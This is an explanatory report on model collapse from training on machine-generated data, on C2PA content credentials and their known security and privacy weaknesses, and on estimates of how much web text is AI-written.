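Pretraining corpora consist mostly of web pages, few of which carry a promise like the one behind the Authors Guild's mark. The best-known reason to care whether people wrote these pages is model collapse, the worry that models will get steadily worse if developers keep training new ones on the output of older ones. The effect is real and easy to derive, but its size depends on what else the developers train on.

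### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest published case of model collapse uses numbers instead of text. A program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculates their mean and their variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. It then discards those numbers, draws 100 new ones from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeats the process with the new numbers.

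The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It is slightly too small on average, because a sample's mean lies closer to the numbers in that sample than the true mean does. With *n* numbers per round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is:

$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} \sigma_0^2$$

With *n* = 100, 99% of the variance is left after one round and about 37% after 100 rounds.

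Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects this bias, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves 96%, so a typical run loses variance even though the average over all runs stays the same. After 100 rounds of 100 numbers each, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance, compared with about 13% when dividing by *n*. The mean also drifts, since nothing pulls it back to where it started.

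Training on model-generated text can permanently remove rare words from what later models learn. Suppose a corpus contains a million words, and a certain place name occurs in it once. A model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly then generates a new corpus of a million words. The chance that the name never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, and if it doesn't appear, a model trained only on the new corpus can't learn it. The chance is still about 37% for a word that occurs once in a larger corpus, if the new corpus is the same size as the original.

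Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data. Besides sampling, they blame two sources of error: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token passage from the collection and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another, and repeated the process. The published samples run to the ninth generation.

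The researchers measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed a random 10% of it into each generation's training set, they found "only minor degradation".

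The samples look worse than the numbers. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a confused account of Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The experiment is weak evidence about how today's models will develop. The researchers didn't train models from scratch, because they judged that doing so at a larger scale would harm the environment too much. They also generated text with a method that favours the most likely continuations, which reduces variety by itself. Above all, in the severe version of the experiment they discarded all the real text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do.

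### Replacing data or adding to it

Developers have tended to enlarge their corpora over time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of using each generation's synthetic data, either replacing the earlier data with it or adding it to all the earlier data, including the original real data.

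Their mathematical results concern linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the price of a flat, from a weighted sum of inputs such as size and age. Each model's predictions, with some random noise added, become training data for the next. Let *d* be the number of inputs, *n* the number of examples added per round and σ² the variance of the noise. After *t* rounds, the error on real data is:

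$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\; t \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error. If data accumulates, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model only 1/*i* as much. Error is measured as a square, so the batch adds 1/*i*² as much error as the first one did. However many rounds there are, the total stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from the first round.

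Accumulating also gives later models more data to train on, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which each training set is as large as the accumulated one but comes entirely from the latest model. The table shows how many times larger the error is than after the first round:

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
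|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

Using more synthetic data slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Keeping the old data stops the growth, even though only 1% of the accumulated data is real after 100 rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch each round. The models' error rose when synthetic stories replaced the original ones, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the originals. A larger but purely synthetic dataset again slowed the rise in error without preventing it.

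The original data in this experiment was TinyStories, a set of kindergarten-level stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment is therefore evidence for keeping the original data, but it can't show that that data must come from people.

Image models trained on photographs of faces did less well. Accumulating data slowed their decline considerably, but the error still rose. The generated faces continued to vary in broad features such as gender, but details such as glasses and other accessories largely disappeared.

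### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether those faces count as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. They then weighed the published results by how realistic the experiments were, and forecast what would happen to large models trained on web data:

| What counts as collapse | Forecast |
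|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Error on real data rises at all | None given |
| Error grows without limit over the generations | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | None given |
| Additional training data reduces error at a different rate | May happen |
| Whole kinds of data disappear or blur together | Will happen, extent unclear |
| Rare cases disappear | Will happen, extent unclear |
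| Models produce things unlike any real data | None given |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Similarly, perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50% above its starting level, so the model did not collapse if collapse means that perplexity grows without limit.

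Rylan Schaeffer was also a lead author of the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the forecast comes from a participant in that dispute. Important information could still be lost even if the forecast is right. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate how long total collapse would take in a model that only copies word frequencies, like the one in the place-name example. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, so with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing. But in the place-name example, the name had a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

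### When 1% is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. They also analyse linear regression, but with a single round of training. A fixed share *p* of the examples comes from a source whose answers are systematically wrong, and *c*² is the average squared gap between its answers and the correct ones. When there are many more examples (*n*) than inputs (*d*), the error is roughly:

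$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table gives the error for 100 inputs, with σ² and *c*² both set to 1:

| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

With 1% synthetic data, the error stops falling at about 0.0001, however much data the developer adds in the same proportions. In that sense the claim about 1% is correct. But this floor scales with the square of the synthetic share, so it is 2,500 times lower than the floor with 50% synthetic data. People often repeat the warning without that detail. For example, Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery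 is nearly impossible.

The optimistic and pessimistic papers make different assumptions about the mistakes in synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each round adds fresh random noise, whose effect shrinks as data accumulates, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic source makes the same mistakes no matter how many examples it supplies. Lambert draws the same distinction between noisy human preference data and biased synthetic data.

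The papers also use different standards for collapse, and their results are compatible. After 100 rounds of accumulation, a developer has 100 times as much data as at the start. If all of it were real, the error would be about a hundredth of its original size. Instead, it is 1.63 times its original size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that there is no collapse because the error is bounded. By the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues, the same result is a collapse because the extra data did not reduce the error.

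The researchers' experiments partly support the theory. The performance of small networks trained to read handwritten digits levelled off as predicted. In tests with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, adding synthetic stories slowed improvement. The researchers expect improvement would eventually stop or become very slow, but they didn't train on enough data to see this.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested whether a developer could solve the problem by giving synthetic examples less weight. When real data is plentiful and the synthetic source is poor, the best weight for the synthetic examples is close to zero, which is nearly the same as discarding them. Even to discard them, the developer has to know which examples are synthetic, and usually can't tell from a scraped web page.

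Other experiments hold the share of synthetic text constant over several generations. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) trained seven generations of GPT-2 on mixtures of synthetic text and fresh human text. Performance nearly levelled off when some of the text was human but kept worsening when all of it was synthetic. Combining text from several models weakened the effect. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against relying on a few synthetic sources and calls real human data the standard remedy.

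Synthetic text on the web comes from many companies' models, which may have learned from each other's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. In one example, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first and a stable source. A model stays sound only if every model it learns from has a direct or indirect link to a stable source, such as human data. A developer who scrapes the web can't trace most text that far back.

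### Checking synthetic data before using it

Developers often check synthetic data before using it, but these analyses assume they do not. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are characteristic numbers of a square grid of numbers, and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. The answer that the model rated most likely was within 1% of the truth in 19.2% of cases, while the best of the 50 was that close in 60.4%. The model could often produce an accurate answer but often did not rate it the most likely.

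A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, can help to pick out the good answers without being perfect. For questions with two possible answers, let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, training succeeds if the share of wrong answers before checking is below:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}$$

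If the verifier keeps 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, this limit is 80%. If 700 of 1,000 generated answers are wrong, the verifier keeps 240 correct answers and 140 wrong ones, and the model learns the right rule from the majority. If 850 are wrong, it keeps 120 correct answers and 170 wrong ones, and the model learns the opposite rule. Real training has no such sharp boundary, because data is limited and most questions have more than two possible answers.

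A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues trained a model on news summaries written by Llama 2, and it did worse when the newer Llama 3 selected the summaries than when Llama 2 selected its own.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that a model retrained many times on synthetic data checked by a verifier ends up matching the verifier, including its mistakes. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve for several rounds and then level off or get worse.

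They saw something similar when they trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the generated pictures of each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better). A generator trained on 60,000 real pictures scored 17.56. Without a verifier, the pictures deteriorated badly.

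The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 human examples, so this result doesn't show that 500 alone can do nearly as well. In a similar experiment with news summaries, the verifier compared each generated summary with one written by a person. Both experiments still needed human data, which reached the model through the verifier. When Yi and colleagues used verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

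Even a verifier that knows the right answers can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts an answer only if it lies within a set distance of the truth. If the developer retrains the whole model, strict checks can shrink the original model's error by a constant factor each round. If the developer retrains only part of the model, which takes less computation, tightening the checks reduces the error at first but can then increase it, partly because too few examples pass.

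Synthetic data is easiest to use safely where a program can check it. Elsewhere, a person or a reward model usually does the checking, and a reward model has the faults of its preference data, including any judgments that raters copied from a chatbot. Checking can also reduce variety while raising quality. Yi and colleagues observed that their image verifier tended to reject the kinds of digits that were harder to generate.

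### Mixing human and rephrased text

The largest of these pretraining experiments is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Meta and Virginia Tech, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. The first was web pages that a model had rephrased, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook chapters that a model had written on topics taken from the web.

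With a large training budget, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text. The best mixtures settled at around 30% rephrased text. These results are far from the harm that warnings about 1% synthetic text suggest, although natural text still made up most of the best mixtures.

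Textbook-style data did worse than rephrased pages. Training on it alone led to clearly higher error than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds did not. Kang and colleagues say the textbook results show patterns that theories of model collapse predict. One plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps much of the information its human author put into it, whereas the content of a new textbook chapter comes mainly from the model that generated it.

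A larger generator did not always produce better training data. Text rephrased by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and its encyclopedia-style text was consistently worse.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of rephrasing, because the natural text came from an unfiltered web archive. Some of the improvement may come from cleaning up messy pages, which a good filter could do without any rewriting. The team also measured mainly how well models predicted text, not how well they reasoned or answered questions. They trained only one generation of models, so the results don't show what would happen if the next generation learned from pages that these models had rephrased.

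### Where certified human text would help

A developer who keeps old human text and checks new synthetic text can probably avoid the severe form of model collapse. Neither precaution requires writers to prove they are human. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading labs have already collected large amounts of human data. The case for certifying new human text therefore depends on what the old text lacks and what checking tends to remove.

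Old text contains nothing about events that happened after it was collected. Someone who attends a council meeting and describes the vote adds facts that no earlier model could supply. Whether the writer worked unaided matters little here, because a chatbot can tidy the report without changing the facts. A certificate of human authorship would also be poor evidence that the vote happened as described. A developer who wants new information needs to know that the source is reliable, so a signature from a known newspaper may be more useful than proof that an anonymous person typed the words.

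Unaided work matters more for variety. A corpus as uniform as the crowdworkers' machine-aided summaries would teach a model a narrower range of styles. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so a model that loses those cases serves those groups worse. Certifying text as human wouldn't fix this alone, since most human writing is ordinary. A developer would still have to look for unusual human text.

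Human text may be needed most in small languages. Suppose, for illustration, that a language has 10 million words of human text online and 40 million words of poor machine translation. The translations are a negligible part of the whole web but 80% of the text a model can learn from in that language. In the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, a synthetic share of 80% gives an error floor 6,400 times as high as a share of 1%, if the synthetic text is equally bad in both cases.

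People who write in small languages may also be among the hardest to certify, because some have no passport or live far from an Orb. If developers preferred certified text, they could end up with even less text in these languages, where they need it most.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the companies that build and run models could share the information needed to trace machine-written text. Human writers would not have to do anything. Sharing this information would help only with text from companies that took part, and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer without telling anybody.

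## C2PA content credentials

Companies that run models and camera makers can also record a file's origin in the file itself. The best-known method is the content credential, a signed record that stays with the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the standard to an Adobe project and a joint project of the BBC and Microsoft, and names Leica's M11-P of October 2023 as the first consumer camera to support it. In February 2026, the coalition counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications (C2PA, 2026).

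Content credentials mainly support integrity, one of the four conditions for human origin. They can also include a statement about whether a person or a model made the content, but a reader has to trust the signer that this statement is true.

### From the camera to the website

Under version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, a supporting camera that saves a picture as a JPEG also writes several assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One contains details of the camera, another a thumbnail of the picture, and a third a hash of the file. The camera then lists these assertions, with a hash of each, in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file.

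If someone later changes the camera model in the record, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they change the hash as well, the signature no longer matches the claim.

The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest that contains the hash is inside the file. The camera therefore leaves a stated range of bytes out of the hash. In one of the specification's examples, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. Changing a single pixel alters bytes outside that range, so the hash no longer matches.

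At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph and uses a generative tool to remove a parked car. The editing program leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, signed with a different key. The new manifest records that the program opened the camera's picture, cropped it and altered it with a model. It also contains a hash that identifies the camera's manifest and a hash of the finished picture. The program can also record which part the model changed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper on version 2.4, gives the example of a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle where a tree used to be.

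From then on, a checker can compare only the newest hash with the file, because the original picture is no longer there. So the link between the published picture and the one Ines took depends on accurate records from both the camera and the editing program. The camera's signed thumbnail helps because it shows roughly what the street looked like in the original picture.

The newspaper's website then makes a smaller copy, which changes nearly every byte. The site can sign a third manifest for the copy or publish it with no record. A site that keeps the record can also show it to readers. YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label in 2024, although PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) notes that videos needed a careful workflow to qualify.

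### What a checker reports

Software called a validator checks the hashes and the signature, then the signer's certificate. C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to makers of cameras and software. If the certificate leads back to an authority on this list, the validator labels the manifest "Trusted". If it does not, but everything else is in order, the manifest is only "Valid". Users can also add signers they know personally to a list of their own.

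| What happened to the picture | What the validator should report |
|---|---|
| Nothing since the last signature | Trusted, with the recorded history |
| Someone changed a pixel and did not sign again | The picture does not match its hash |
| Someone altered the recorded history | The history does not match the signed claim |
| Someone signed it with a certificate from outside the list | Valid, but not Trusted |
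| Someone removed the record | No record found |

Removing an image's content credentials leaves no sign that it ever had them. A validator therefore cannot distinguish an AI image stripped of its credentials from a photograph taken with an old camera that doesn't add them. For this reason, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of a file without credentials as unresolved.

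The C2PA specification describes a way to recover some lost manifests. The signer can store a copy of the manifest online, and software can find it using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's visible features. A screenshot removes the manifest but may preserve the watermark or fingerprint. However, a fingerprint can also match a near-duplicate, so it is weaker evidence than a hash, and neither method can recover a manifest if nobody stored a copy.

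### The kind of source

The most relevant field for training data is the digital source type. Its values come mainly from a vocabulary maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera or other device recorded it from life |
| digitalCreation | A person created it with non-generative tools |
| humanEdits | A person changed it with non-generative tools |
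| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model changed it or added to it |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model produced it |

The white paper recommends "humanEdits" for content that a person produced, but its worked example is an AI-generated picture that a person then edited. A developer who kept every file with "humanEdits" in its newest manifest would also keep AI-generated pictures that somebody had cropped. To avoid this, the developer has to follow the chain of manifests back to the start, but the chain may end early at a file that never had a manifest.

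The signer chooses the value, and a valid signature doesn't make it true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) advises readers to trust the content only as far as they trust the signer. The C2PA specification also leaves readers to decide whether the assertions are true, so "Trusted" can be a misleading name for a manifest whose certificate is on the right list.

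How reliable the field is depends on what the signer could observe. A company that signs its own model's output knows that the model produced it. A camera detects only that light reached its sensor, and the light may have come from a screen showing an AI image. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 it covers still images and not video. A writing program such as Grammarly Authorship has the least evidence and may label a retyped chatbot answer as human work.

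C2PA can describe mixed authorship. In one of the white paper's examples, a writing program marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of a section in a PDF as the work of an AI assistant. A separate assertion can describe the model and the level of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided". A developer could use these records to keep a person's paragraphs and discard the model's. But the oversight level is optional, and programs may leave out the location of a change if they can't determine it.

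### Plain text

Text matters most for language models, and it is the hardest format to sign because a plain text file contains only characters, with no separate place for a manifest like the one in a JPEG or PDF. Version 2.3 encodes the manifest in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between different forms of the visible character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. The manifest becomes a long run of these characters, which should stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it.

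In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note to the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this method breaks the rules for using variation selectors. They concede that C2PA recommends placing the characters where they are unlikely to disturb searching or the display of text. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, the C2PA specification recommends it only where no other method is feasible. Web pages and source code have their own methods, and a signer can also keep the manifest in a separate file.

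The method is cumbersome for short texts. The 4,213-byte manifest in the specification's example becomes 4,213 invisible characters. If Marta's explanation of her −2 is 200 characters long, a manifest of that size is 21 times as long as the text it describes. If someone quotes one paragraph from a signed article, the quotation either lacks the manifest or includes one whose hash no longer matches the text. Software that cleans scraped text may also delete the invisible characters.

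C2PA has supported plain text for less than a year, so almost all text on the web predates that support. Human writers have had little reason to sign their text so far, and adoption depends partly on legal pressure to mark AI output. Constable and Hadley reported in January that Microsoft, a C2PA member, would argue that an EU rule on such marking should not apply to plain text. If regulators agree, AI companies will have less reason to sign it.

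### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera with an update on 27 August 2025. Adam Horshack discovered a fault and showed that the camera could put a valid signature on an AI-generated image. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and then suspended the service. The fault disproved the assumption that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had just recorded, even though the hash and the signature both worked as designed.

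Nikon responded by revoking all the certificates it had issued for the service, making them invalid before they expired. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, none of the credentials from that period can serve as proof of provenance any more. This also affected honest photographers, but Nikon could hardly have been more selective, because a signature on a forged picture looks the same as one on a real photograph.

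A revocation works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that a complete solution would require changes to the validators, and heise's *Photo news* reported that some checking sites still accepted the forged images. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than six months after the revocation, Adobe's validator still showed the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

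Google's Pixel Camera app was involved in a failure similar to that of Nikon's camera. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that a validator accepted as an unedited photograph from the app.

### The critics and the coalition

Golaszewski and colleagues, mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe their study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 do not achieve even the two security goals C2PA claims for them, which are to detect tampering with the record and with the protected part of the file. The main reason is that the specification lets validators skip the check for revoked certificates, so a forger can keep using a stolen key.

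They also demonstrated several narrower problems:

- Location: Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in the range of bytes that the hash skips. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
- Time: The researchers replaced the independent time-stamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date as if nothing had happened.
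- Expiry: An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Such failures are partly due to expired certificates.

A camera's manifest stops being valid when the camera's certificate expires, unless a trusted time-stamp proves that the camera signed the picture while the certificate was still valid. The specification's statement that the manifest "would remain valid indefinitely" depends on that time-stamp. A developer who stores signed data for years would therefore benefit from checking it on arrival and keeping the result.

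C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a certificate reveals that somebody is looking at a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but the specification forbids this. The skipped bytes also protect privacy, since a photographer can delete a location later without breaking the signature. The researchers suggest using additional signatures for such deletions.

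C2PA (2025) defends its design as a combination of established, "battle-tested" technologies. Golaszewski and colleagues accept this defence of the cryptography, but not of the way the specification puts it together. They also criticise C2PA's certification programme, which relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine source code. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

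The revocation problem is probably the most serious one for buyers of training data. A false location affects one photograph, but someone with a single stolen key could certify a million machine-written texts as human work, and validators might keep accepting them after the theft became known.

### What platforms keep and show

Even a valid record is of little use if websites discard it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube added a warning, and it put it in the video's description, according to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces part of the Post's report.

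Larger tests gave somewhat better results. Indicator, a publication about online deception, shared 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In another audit of the same five platforms, Indicator used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, although its owner, Meta, made one of the tools.

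These tests counted visible labels, but a developer who scrapes the web needs to know whether the file still contains its record. A platform might keep the record without showing it, or read the record, add a label and then delete the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that most ways of uploading a file remove its credentials, as do screenshots and re-encoding. Some files lose their credentials before upload. The Decoder found that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept or lost theirs depending on how the user saved them.

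The tests also covered only AI content, which platforms have promised to label. A photographer who wants to prove that a picture is real needs the same platforms to preserve its provenance record, but few people have asked platforms to show these records.

### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

A record that proves where a picture came from can also expose the person who took it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. If the software has put her details into the footage, the file could identify her, even though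 she used no AI.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the standard doesn't require a name. The signer is usually the maker of the camera or software. People who want credit for their work can add a separate *Identity Assertion*, which links a named person to a file. Later manifests can remove earlier assertions. C2PA also "strongly" encourages companies to let creators control what the record includes but doesn't require it, so much depends on each program's default settings and whether users notice them.

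Leaving the photographer's name out of a manifest may not keep her anonymous. If a camera has its own certificate, anyone can see that the same camera signed two pictures, so someone who publishes one under her own name and another anonymously has identified herself. Personhood credentials prevent this kind of link by using a different pseudonym for each service, but a camera's signature stays the same wherever the picture goes. C2PA warns that a manifest may also contain the prompts someone gave a model, which can include personal information.

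People who face these risks can remove the record before sharing a file. This protects them but leaves their pictures without evidence of origin, and these may be the pictures whose authenticity a company or government will dispute.

### Choosing training data by credential

C2PA proposes using credentials in training, though mainly after the developer has chosen the data. A special assertion can contain hashes of a whole collection of files, and the white paper suggests using it to link a model's output to the dataset that trained the model. A labelling company could use the same assertion to show that nobody had altered a batch of grades since the company signed them. The white paper gives no example of a developer that used credentials to select its training data.

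To see what such a selection would achieve, suppose a developer scrapes a million images, of which 600,000 are human photographs and 400,000 are AI-generated. Assume that 1% of the photographs and 70% of the AI images started out with a credential, and that websites removed four out of five of those records. All these numbers are invented:

| | Human photographs | AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped | 600,000 | 400,000 |
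| Credential still attached | 1,200 | 56,000 |
| No credential | 598,800 | 344,000 |

If the developer discards the 56,000 images marked as AI, the share of AI images falls only from 40% to about 36%. If the developer keeps only the photographs certified as human, 1,200 of the million images remain. If websites left every credential intact, discarding the marked images would reduce the AI share to about 17%, but only 6,000 photographs would be certified as human.

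Some of those photographs would carry a refusal to allow AI training. Documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe project that preceded C2PA, lists a "Do not train" assertion, which lets owners state whether others may use their work for data mining or AI training. People who care what happens to their work are the most likely to sign it, so many signers may also refuse. If half of the 1,200 photographs carried a refusal, a developer who respected the refusals would have 600 left.

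The refusal expresses the owner's wishes but can't stop anyone from copying the file. Like the rest of the record, it is lost when a website removes the manifest, and a developer who scrapes the stripped copy couldn't see it, even if they were willing to comply.

The work left after excluding refusals would also be an unrepresentative sample of human work. Organisations that want the widest audience have good reason to sign and little reason to refuse. The British government, for example, announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* in October 2026 that it was trying out credentials. If the same pattern held for text, a corpus of signed writing without refusals could contain many official announcements and few novels.

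## Selecting human text from the web without credentials

Almost no text on the web has a credential, so a developer who wants human writing needs other evidence. They can check when the text was written, run a detector on it, or look for a mark that an AI company has put on its model's output.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

Recent estimates of AI-generated content on the web range from 10% to 74%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The broadest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but only its English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and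 colleagues, 2026) studied newly published pages in the Internet Archive, and *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles.

| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share | Detector and its known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
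| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 24% | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with a correction for their errors |
| He and Govindan | 2,839 English sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% | Binoculars on 15 pages per site, which wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages published by mid-2025 | About 35% | Pangram v3, which made no mistakes on test texts of more than 50 words |
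| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% | Average of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of human articles |

The age of the pages explains much of the difference. A page from 2015 that is still online counts in the first two studies but not in the last two. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share rose from 10% to 35%. That matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but partly by coincidence, since the Dolezal figure covers only pages from about mid-2025. The 35% also leaves out most pages, because it includes only those with a publication date. Pew Research Center, which published the Bestvater study, says that 10 to 15% of pages had one.

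The studies also use different thresholds for calling text machine-written. He and Govindan count a site as machine-written only if nearly all of its prose comes from a model, whereas Graphite counts any article that is mostly AI-written. The highest figure, 74%, is the share of new pages that contain any AI-generated material. It comes from the marketing company Ahrefs, as Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) report in *Future of AI Models*.

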